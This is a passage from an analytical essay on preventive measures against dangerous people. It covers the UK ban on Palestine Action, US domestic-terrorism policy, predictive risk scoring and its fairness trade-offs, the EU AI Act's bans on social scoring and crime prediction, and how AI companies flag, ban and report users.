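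A government expert group unanimously supported a ban on Palestine Action in March 2025. On 20 June, activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military planes, and Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, confirmed her decision to ban the group the same day. According to *Palestine Action ~ judicial review*, a post on the legal blog obiterj (2026), the Commons approved the order on 2 July and the Lords on 3 July, and it took effect on 5 July. The order also listed the Maniacs Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi network, and the Russian Imperial Movement, a white-supremacist group. Members of Parliament could not amend it, so they had to ban all three groups or none.

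Belonging to Palestine Action or inviting support for it now carries up to 14 years in prison. It is also an offence to express an opinion that supports the group while being reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it, and displaying a sign that suggests support can bring six months. Protesters tested the ban by holding signs that read "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action". Common Dreams' *'Travesty of Justice'* (2026) gives Amnesty International's count of more than 3,300 arrests by June 2026, over 2,000 of them just for holding such signs. HR NEWS, in *Britain's Crackdown on Palestine Solidarity*, cites Home Office statistics of more than 3,600 arrests in the year to June. The campaigners who organise the protests put the total at around 4,200 by early November, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense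 company* (2026).

Many of the protesters expected to be arrested and wanted to show how broad the ban was, so the number of arrests partly reflects how well they organised. An arrest is also not a conviction. But the law turned a large peaceful protest into thousands of terrorism cases. There were about 1,400 arrests for each of the three acts of terrorism the government attributes to Palestine Action.

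Ammori challenged the ban, and the courts disagreed about it. In February 2026, three High Court judges sitting as a Divisional Court ruled in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that the ban was unlawful. They concluded that the group promoted its cause through crime, and noted that Ammori had not disputed that some of its actions met the legal definition of terrorism. But they found that only a very small number did, and that prosecutors could deal with those under ordinary criminal law. They also found that Cooper had departed from her own policy by counting the extra powers a ban would give the police to disrupt the group as a reason to impose it.

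Five appeal judges reversed the ruling in June. The Court of Appeal's *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) summarises their reasons. The judges accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who support the Palestinian cause and fear breaking the law by accident. They gave more weight to the risk of future attacks, which experts thought were becoming more serious, and found no milder measure that would work. They gave the home secretary wide discretion because the case involved national security. They also held that she had no duty to hear from the group before banning it.

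The two courts' disagreement about the minister's policy matters for any law of this kind. Every ban makes a group easier to disrupt, so that benefit cannot help a minister decide which groups to ban. The High Court wanted a reason particular to the group. The appeal judges replied that the policy was never meant to restrict the minister's discretion, and that she had to consider everything Palestine Action did, whether or not it was terrorism. Their reading lets her take full account of what a dangerous group does, but it means her policy does little to restrain her. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, complains that the law was already broad and that ministers now have broad powers as well.

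Part of the evidence is secret. The Court of Appeal's full ruling, *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), mentions a separate closed judgment on material that the home secretary had relied on. Special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance, could argue about such material on Ammori's behalf, but she could not see it. The Supreme Court heard her appeal in early November 2026, then took further arguments in private, and had not ruled by 3 December.

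Her lawyer told the Supreme Court that only three of the group's 385 actions in five years met the definition of terrorism. The lawyer also said it was the first of nearly 100 banned organisations to be banned solely for damaging property. The share of actions that count as terrorism is a poor measure of danger, since most of what any violent organisation does is not violent. In a raid near Bristol in 2024, an activist fractured a police officer's spine with a sledgehammer. The group worked in secret cells and published a manual on avoiding detection. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that two leading Jewish organisations told the court that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses. A group of Jewish supporters of the Palestinians called this a "fundamental misrepresentation" that confused opposition to Israel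 with antisemitism.

Ordinary criminal law also worked against the people who carried out the raids. On 3 December a London jury convicted eight activists of burglary and criminal damage, and six of them also of violent disorder, for breaking into an Elbit subsidiary in Kent, one of the three incidents that the government counts as terrorism. None of these convictions depended on the ban, whose distinctive effect was to criminalise people who stayed outside the factories. That effect is a better reason to call the ban mission creep than its treatment of the raiders.

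Later in November the UN Human Rights Committee published its first comprehensive recommendations on freedom of association. UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case* reports that the committee criticised vague laws against "extremism" but did not mention Palestine Action. Its vice-chair named Britain and Russia among the countries whose conduct had prompted the recommendations. The British and Russian cases still differ, because Ammori won in one British court and could publicly argue her case in two more, while nobody could defend the "LGBT movement" in Russia.

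### The 2025 American memorandum

On 25 September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on "Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence", known as NSPM-7. It cites the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk two weeks earlier, the killing of a health-insurance executive, the attempts on Trump's life and a sharp rise in attacks on immigration officers. The government reasons that organised, well-funded networks are behind such violence, and that investigators should therefore find them and intervene before anyone attacks. Trump instructed the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate such networks and the Treasury to trace their money. In December the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts might constitute domestic terrorism.

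Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, object most to a passage on motives, which lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads of the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. The Constitution protects all these opinions, and they are a very poor way to identify violent people. Suppose 20 million Americans strongly hold at least one of them, including all 200 people who are planning political violence. Only one in 100,000 people with such opinions would then be planning violence.

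The president's defenders can argue that he directed investigators at criminal conspiracies and that criminal investigators routinely consider motive. The memorandum creates no new crime. The federal definition of domestic terrorism requires acts dangerous to human life, a stricter test than Britain's, and no statute lets the president ban a domestic group as Cooper banned Palestine Action. For most targets, the danger is the investigation itself. A charity may lose its donors and its bank account while the FBI investigates it, even if the agents find nothing.

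### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general case for preventive policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists did not know this in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made such a weapon from glass, metal and an electric current.

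His answer depends on what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He argues that under these conditions a technology like the easy bomb would almost certainly lead to disaster. One remedy would be policing so effective that it stops nearly everyone who tries to cause one.

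Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8,000 people. To have even a 50% chance of stopping them all, the police would need about a 99.991% chance of stopping each one. If they achieved this with a system that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 harmless people, and about 99% of everyone it flagged would be innocent.

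Bostrom describes a system of this kind, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that such surveillance would be good on balance if it were. He writes that it could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that building a system capable of total surveillance is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on.

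People who cite the argument for policing usually give these caveats too little weight. Humanity could lose its future to a permanent tyranny as well as to a black ball. If preventive policing lowered the risk of a black ball by two percentage points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by three, it would make the world less safe even by Bostrom's own standards. Nobody knows the real numbers. The argument does justify tight control of dangerous materials such as enriched uranium, because inspectors can check for uranium without judging anybody's character or beliefs.

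### The fanaticism criteria and Indonesia

In their essay on ideological fanaticism, Althaus and his co-authors try to define dangerous beliefs by three criteria, without naming any creed. The first is moral certainty, which stops a fanatic from learning that he is wrong. The second is seeing enemies as evil, which removes his sympathy for them. The third is a willingness to use any means, which excludes many harmless people from the definition, such as a devout pacifist who is sure that everyone else is damned.

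They chose the word "fanaticism" over "extremism" partly because a fanatical ideology can become mainstream, and it is the better term. "Extremist" describes someone's distance from the political centre, and in Russia the government decides where the centre is. The Nazis were close to the centre of German politics once they held power, but would still have met all three criteria for fanaticism.

A sociologist from Indonesia objected that the essay looks for danger in the wrong place, because confident and apparently rational worldviews can be as dangerous as open zealotry. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments that presented themselves as defenders of freedom.

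One co-author of the essay agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the killings, but blamed fanatical anti-communism, which divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. In the co-author's view, the killings therefore fitted the criteria and showed democracies failing to live up to their principles. Another reader pointed out that Marxists excuse Stalin in the same way. The co-author answered that the cases differ in structure, because American officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public, and the government eventually released the documents, whereas a communist party that removes every check on its own power is following its doctrine.

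This is a good defence of liberal institutions, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants officials to apply the criteria. If anti-communism was the fanatical ideology of 1965, some of the people running American foreign policy were fanatics. They would easily have found certainty and tribalism among Indonesian communists, and would hardly have looked for either in themselves. An American diplomat later acknowledged giving the Indonesian army lists naming several thousand communists. The eventual release of the documents helped historians, but it came too late to protect the people on those lists.

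### Powers that governments gave up

Mission creep is common enough that some critics treat it as inevitable, but several governments have narrowed such powers or lost them in court.

In September 2003 London police used the Terrorism Act to search Kevin Gillan, who was on his way to protest at an arms fair, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist. The Act let officers search people without suspicion in areas a senior officer had designated. Recorded searches under this power rose from 33,177 in 2004–05 to 117,278 in 2007–08. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in January 2010 that the power was too broad and lacked safeguards. The government stopped using it to search people without suspicion that July, and Parliament replaced it with a much narrower power in 2012.

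An appeal to the commission that Straw mentioned in 1999 also got a group removed from the British list. In 2001 Britain banned the People's Mujahedin of Iran, which had once carried out attacks on the Iranian government. The commission found in 2007 that ministers could not reasonably believe the group was still involved in terrorism, and the government lifted the ban the next year. In the United States, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, after a leak and a court defeat. In 2020 it let the underlying section of the Patriot Act expire, which shows that an expiry date can work.

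Even Russia has narrowed its extremism law once, after an outcry over people prosecuted for sharing pictures online. From the end of 2018, a first offence of inciting hatred no longer led to a criminal trial. The law's other powers stayed, and courts later used them against Navalny's organisation and the "LGBT movement". Russia had already left the Council of Europe when the European Court of Human Rights condemned the ban on Jehovah's Witnesses in June 2022, and it ignored the judgment.

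Publishing figures does not seem to be enough by itself to stop these powers from spreading. The American courts have reported on secret searches every year since 2007, and the known figures rose steeply with no sign that Congress objected. The successful challenges needed someone outside the government who could overrule it. Even then, Gillan and Quinton waited more than six years for their judgment, and the Iranian group spent seven years on the list.

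## Automated risk scores and the laws that ban some of them

British police searching people under the Terrorism Act had to pick out each person on the street, but software can score a whole population overnight and give officers a ranked list. Such scoring is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits or behaviour. A few officials and programmers decide what kind of person the software will flag, often long before anyone looks at an individual case.

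### How a score is built

Suppose a police force wants to know which activists will turn violent at protests. Building and using a score takes seven steps:

1. Data: programmers collect records such as arrests, phone contacts and social media posts.
2. Outcome label: they choose past examples of what they want to predict. Nobody has a list of everyone who was violent at a protest, so they use a list of people whom the police arrested for it.
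3. Model: a program works out which features in the data went together with arrest.
4. Score: the program rates each activist from 0 to 100 by how closely he resembles the people on the list.
5. Threshold: a police chief decides that 80 is high enough to act on.
6. Action: officers visit the people above 80, search their phones or keep them away from the next march.
7. New data: officers record what they find, and the programmers use these records to build next year's model.

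Labeling outcomes is the easiest step to overlook. If officers arrest opposition marchers for shoving but send government supporters home with a warning, a model trained on those arrests will learn that supporting the opposition predicts violence. Leaving party membership out of the data won't help much, because the model can pick up the same pattern from the newspapers people read or the districts they live in. A minister could get this result without changing the program, just by influencing whom the police arrest.

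The last step can then make the error grow. Suppose there are 1,000 opposition supporters and 1,000 government supporters, and 10% of each group break some minor law every year. The police can check 200 people a year. In the first year, they check 120 opposition supporters, perhaps only because of where the police stations are, and each year the software moves 20 checks to the group with more recorded offences.

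| Year | Checks on opposition | Checks on government side | Offences found, opposition | Offences found, government side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 140 | 60 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 180 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

By the fourth year the police find nine times as many offences among opposition supporters, although the two groups behave identically. Anyone who looks only at the offences will think the software was right. A milder rule that divided next year's checks in proportion to this year's offences would keep the split at 120 and 80 indefinitely.

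An auditor could expose this feedback loop by dividing each group's offences by its checks, which gives 10% for both groups every year. This requires the police to record checks that found nothing. The loop is weaker for crimes that come to light wherever the police are, such as murder, which usually leaves a body. It is stronger for extremist posts, which officers find mainly in the accounts they read.

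### Xinjiang's platform

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to SecurityWeek, it draws data from facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits. The authorities run it as part of a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism", which has affected 13 million Turkic Muslims.

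Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reconstructs part of the system from a phone app that police officers use to connect to it. Between January 2018 and February 2019, researchers took apart a copy of the app with the help of a Berlin security company. They found that officers had to watch 36 types of people. Behaviour treated as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, seldom mixing with neighbours and enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque. When the system flagged someone, officers investigated and used the app to add their findings to the system's data.

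The rules that the researchers could see were simple. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the app prompted an officer to investigate. The app does not show how the central computers weighed all their data, so they may have used more complicated methods. But a government can evidently do this without advanced AI, as long as it has a great deal of data and officials who will act on the result.

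Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities detained some of the people flagged and sent them to political education camps. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. They can hardly have examined so many cases carefully in that time, so they probably detained most of these people on the basis of the flag alone.

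### Lists of future killers and victims

Chicago's police began using a "Strategic Subject List" in 2013 to find people likely to be involved in a shooting, as the gunman or the victim. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the method, and the first version relied heavily on whether a person had been arrested with someone who was later killed. Police commanders were supposed to use the list to prevent violence, for example by visiting people on it to warn them and offer help.

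In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, a research organisation, compared the 426 people on this version of the list with similar people not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting, but the police were more likely to arrest them for one. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after a shooting.

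Fewer than 1% of the city's roughly 400 homicide victims over the following year had been on the list. Even three deaths among 426 people would be a far higher rate than the city's average, so the method found people in danger. But it missed almost everyone who died, and it seems not to have helped those it found. The police department replied that RAND had studied an early version and that later ones predicted better. By then the police had scored nearly 400,000 people. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department had ended the programme in November 2019, and criticised it for counting arrests that never led to a conviction.

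Britain's Ministry of Justice has tried to predict homicide. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents on the work, which officials had called the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The project used police and government records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch said that the data-sharing agreement covered victims as well as offenders, and included information about mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry answered that it used data only on people with at least one conviction, and only to research whether it could improve its existing assessments of offenders.

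Research is a legitimate reason to try this, and testing a model on old records harms nobody directly, but acting on its results would be different. Suppose 200 of 500,000 people on file will kill someone in the coming year, and the model matches the invented test of malevolence, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It would flag 180 of them and 24,990 other people, many of the latter perhaps because they had once asked for psychiatric help.

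### Screening foreign students for their opinions

American officials have also used software to look for political opinions. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", an AI-assisted programme to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The aim was to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other banned organisations. Three weeks later immigration officers arrested Rumeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. Her known political activity was an article she wrote with three others in the student newspaper, urging the university to divest from companies with ties to Israel. She spent more than six weeks in detention before a judge released her.

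Nobody has shown that an AI system picked her out. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, an official from the Department of Homeland Security testified that analysts had looked into more than 5,000 people and written reports on between 100 and 200. Most of the 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous private website that lists critics of Israel. People with a strong political view had therefore chosen most of the names, a task that Axios had led readers to expect software to do. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the Constitution by targeting non-citizens for speech in support of the Palestinians.

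In another operation that spring, immigration officials simply ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got about 6,400 matches. They then ended thousands of students' immigration records. Many matches concerned minor offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped. Students sued all over the country, dozens of judges intervened, and the government began restoring the records within weeks. Only about 0.5% of the names matched, but that low rate doesn't show how many of the people selected were dangerous.

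The government can defend screening foreigners, because every country decides whom to admit and a student who recruits for a terrorist organisation is a proper target. But in June 2025 the State Department told consular officers to search applicants' online accounts for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. Software that used those officers' decisions as its outcome label would learn to detect criticism of the United States, and the department has no record of later violence with which to correct it.

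### Why a score cannot be fair in every way

Even honest officials have to choose between different kinds of fairness. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which makes the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of defendants with that rating in each group went on to reoffend.

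Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two facts are connected. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share who reoffend, and PPV the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Let FPR be the share of harmless people whom the score flags, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom it misses. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

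This is Bayes' rule rearranged. The score correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p gives the share of harmless people who are wrongly flagged.

Chouldechova used records on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The base rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first term is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If 60% of flags are correct and the score misses 35% of reoffenders in both groups, the identity gives a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. If a judge then adds two years to the sentence of everyone flagged, black defendants who would not have reoffended will serve on average about four months more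 than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

A programmer could make the error rates equal instead. If the score wrongly flagged 36% of people who would not reoffend in both groups and still missed 35% of reoffenders, about 65% of the flags on black defendants would be correct but only 54% of those on white defendants, so the same high rating would imply a different chance of reoffending depending on race. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no useful score can have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags unless it makes no mistakes.

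The base rates may themselves be wrong, because records show only the offences that came to the authorities' attention. Suppose that equal shares of opposition and government activists are violent, but police records show violence by 20% of opposition activists and 10% of government activists. Suppose also that a score's flags are equally reliable for both groups, and that it misses the same share of the people recorded as violent in each. The minister can truthfully say that this score passed a recognised test of fairness, but it will flag opposition activists with clean records at more than twice the rate of government activists with clean records.

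### The European bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and two of the bans apply directly to tests of character. One of them, Article 5(1)(c), covers "social scoring", in which AI systems evaluate or classify people over a period of time using their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". Such a system is illegal if the score leads to people being treated badly in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

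The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret much of this broadly. Singling someone out for an extra inspection can count as unfavourable treatment. The score need not be the only cause of the treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. The ban can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. One example of a banned practice is a municipality scoring residents' trustworthiness from things like late library books and too little volunteering, then withdrawing benefits from those who score badly. The guidelines still allow lawful evaluations that use relevant data for a specific purpose, such as a credit score based on income and debts.

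Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Legislators reasoned that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The European Commission's examples of banned systems include one that predicts terrorism from a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

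The word "solely" limits the ban. It does not apply when an AI system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Basing a prediction on other additional factors may also take a system outside the ban, but the Commission wants those factors to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the clause does not ban crime prediction altogether. It does not cover predictions of administrative offences, or predictions about places unless the system uses them to profile a person.

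Police systems that escape the ban on these grounds count as "high-risk". The people who supervise them must be competent to understand the results and must guard against trusting the computer too readily. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, a police force that adds some real evidence to a personality profile avoids the ban without having to meet these duties. Data protection law still applies, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice required individual human review when software flags air passengers as possible terrorists.

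The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, whoever runs it, so a police force that uses an intelligence agency's software for ordinary crime must comply with the act. The Court of Justice has defined national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional or political structures. A dishonest government could apply that definition to a mass protest as well as to a planned coup. The court has held that governments cannot escape EU law just by invoking security, but a victim might not learn of the system in time to complain.

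### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether, and to what extent, its own public authorities can be fined, so a government that wanted to misuse a score could also have exempted itself from the penalty. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the means to enforce them came later. The provisions on fines applied from August 2025, and the European Commission says the rules on enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026. Member states had to name their national authorities by August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). About a year after the bans began, the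 Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under Article 5.

The Omnibus left both clauses unchanged. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the Omnibus added two bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026. They cover intimate images made without consent and, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, material depicting child sexual abuse. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the bans mean, so any reading of them is provisional.

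### A test of dark traits under the two clauses

Suppose a company sells a program called Probity, which reads ten years of a person's posts, emails and recorded speeches and rates their dark traits from 0 to 100.

An electoral commission uses Probity to strike from the ballot every candidate who scores above 80. This looks like illegal social scoring, because Probity infers personality characteristics from years of data and the candidates lose a political right partly because of messages they wrote to friends. The treatment is probably also disproportionate, since a candidate may have a high score without having done anything wrong.

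A government could try to get round the clause by passing a law that limits Probity to speeches and votes in parliament, then arguing that the data come from the same context as the decision. That would answer the first objection but not the second. It could also replace the ten years of data with one recorded interview. The Commission takes "over a certain period of time" to mean more than a one-off rating, so a single test might fall outside the ban, though the Commission also warns against attempts at circumvention. This gap matters because most advocates of screening leaders propose a one-off examination. The other clause would not help the candidates, since a lack of concern for others is not a crime.

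If an employer uses Probity on job applicants and the program reads their private posts, the social scoring ban probably applies, and it is no defence that another company calculated the score. If the program reads only applicants' answers to job-related questions, it is probably legal but counts as a high-risk system, and the duties for such systems start in December 2027. A version that filmed applicants' faces to see whether another person's pain distressed them could violate a third ban, on AI that infers emotions at work. That ban affects the physical tests that some advocates prefer because they are hard to fake. The ban on crime prediction does not normally cover a company protecting its own interests.

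Police use Probity on suspects. If they run it on everybody in a city and question the top 500 as likely murderers, they break Article 5(1)(d). If a witness has seen a man buy a weapon and threaten his neighbour, they may use AI to support their assessment of him, because they already have facts that link him to a crime. Attending a legal demonstration would not be such a fact. But if the government makes unauthorised protest an administrative offence, police can use Probity to predict who will take part without breaking this clause. The Court of Justice can decide that the offence is really criminal, and the social scoring ban might still apply, but arguing either point would require a lawyer and probably take years.

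### The Dutch judgment and American law

A Dutch court had already stopped one such system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), under an older and more general rule. SyRI let government bodies combine records on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other matters to find people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

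The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how it did so. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt their behaviour. It also did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. The court therefore could not establish whether SyRI discriminated against poor people or immigrants. The government did not appeal.

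The Dutch judges' reasoning may be more useful for preventing political abuse than the AI Act's definitions. A minister who rigs a score can choose his data and wording to stay outside Article 5's ban, but he also needs secrecy, which the judges treated as a reason to strike the system down. Their reasoning also applies to simple rules like those in the Xinjiang app, whether or not they legally count as AI.

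The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive about secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year sentence from a judge who referred to his COMPAS score, and COMPAS's developer kept the formula as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores if they receive written warnings about the scores' limits and do not base the sentence on them. The warnings are sensible, but they do not let a defendant find out whether the score is wrong.

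The United States has no federal statute like Article 5, so the legality of a program like Probity would depend on who used it and what they said it measured. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to require a medical examination before offering someone a job. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a well-known personality questionnaire was a medical examination because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness. One of its scales measures psychopathic traits. An employer that screened applicants for "psychopathy" might therefore break the law, but it might be allowed to use similar questions to measure "ruthlessness."

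Americans can rely on the constitutional protection of free speech against the government, as the plaintiffs in Boston did. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise that freedom, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most foreign students.

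## When AI companies decide who is dangerous

The American constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, not private companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can therefore decide which of its users are dangerous, ban them and report them to the police without a judge's approval. Other AI companies have similar powers. They have good reason to use these powers, because a malevolent person could use a capable AI system to plan an attack or break into computers. But a company that uses them carries out all five steps of an anti-malevolence measure itself, from defining the danger to reviewing its own decisions.

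### From usage rules to police reports

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids political campaigning and lobbying, though most of the uses it forbids are plainly harmful, such as threats and terrorism. The company may not want its software to mass-produce propaganda, but campaigning is legal, and the rule would let a biased company ban one party's volunteers and ignore another's. Nobody has shown that OpenAI does this.

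OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and other automated tools search users' conversations for signs of trouble. Trained reviewers read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. If the investigators find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

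Since 2025, OpenAI has required certain developers to provide a government identity document before using its most advanced models. Its software also estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18.

| Safeguard | Who sets the definition | What the user learns | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | OpenAI | The published rules | None against the rules themselves |
| Automatic classifiers | OpenAI | OpenAI promises no notice of a flag | None |
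| Human review | OpenAI | OpenAI promises no notice | None |
| Account ban | OpenAI | That the account no longer works, and perhaps why | Yes, to OpenAI |
| Report to the police | OpenAI, within the limits of privacy law | Perhaps nothing until the police call | None before OpenAI sends the report |
| Identity and age checks | OpenAI | That the company wants proof | An adult whom the software takes for a teenager can prove their age |
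| Restricted access to the strongest functions | OpenAI | That the system refuses a request, or that the company turns down an application | No right to be admitted |

The right to appeal against a ban is weaker than it sounds. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may" tell banned users its reasons and "may" reassess a case if they write in. A user might therefore have to appeal to the company that banned him without knowing why it did so. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, an unverified complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer says that the company closed his organisation's account over routine commands for moving a server, and that the notice had no link for appeals.

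The website No AI Lockout relays figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one reporting period, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed roughly one in 850 of all bans. The share of mistaken bans may be higher, because some innocent people don't appeal and Anthropic judged the appeals itself, though many of the accounts that never appealed probably belonged to spammers. If 1% of the bans were mistakes, 14,500 accounts lost access wrongly and at least 12,800 of them stayed banned.

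### A classifier with 1.2 billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, one in a million of whom is dangerous, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The classifier will flag about 1.2 million innocent people and at most 1,200 dangerous ones. At most about one flag in 1,000 will be correct, even though the classifier's false positive rate is 50 times lower than that of the hypothetical test for malevolence.

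Human reviewers then have to find the 1,200 dangerous users. At five minutes a case, reading one week's flags would take about 100,000 hours, a week's work for 2,500 full-time staff. If the reviewers dismissed 99.9% of the innocent users and missed nobody dangerous, 1,200 innocent people would remain, making up half of those still flagged. Reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate, because they read the same words that led the classifier to flag innocent users, and a crime novelist may ask many of the same questions as a murderer.

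OpenAI reports far fewer people than this. It made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. It may use stricter classifiers than the hypothetical one, and it bans many users without telling the police. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many people it flagged and how many of the referrals led the police to a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

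### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town of about 2,400 people. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local school, and shot herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice-president for global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The company's software had flagged the account in June 2025, and reviewers had considered reporting it but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some saw a real danger, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account.

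Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their claim that the safety team recommended calling the police but company leaders overruled it. The plaintiffs say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the person who managed the company's relations with governments also decided whom to report to them, and he would have had political and commercial reasons for either choice.

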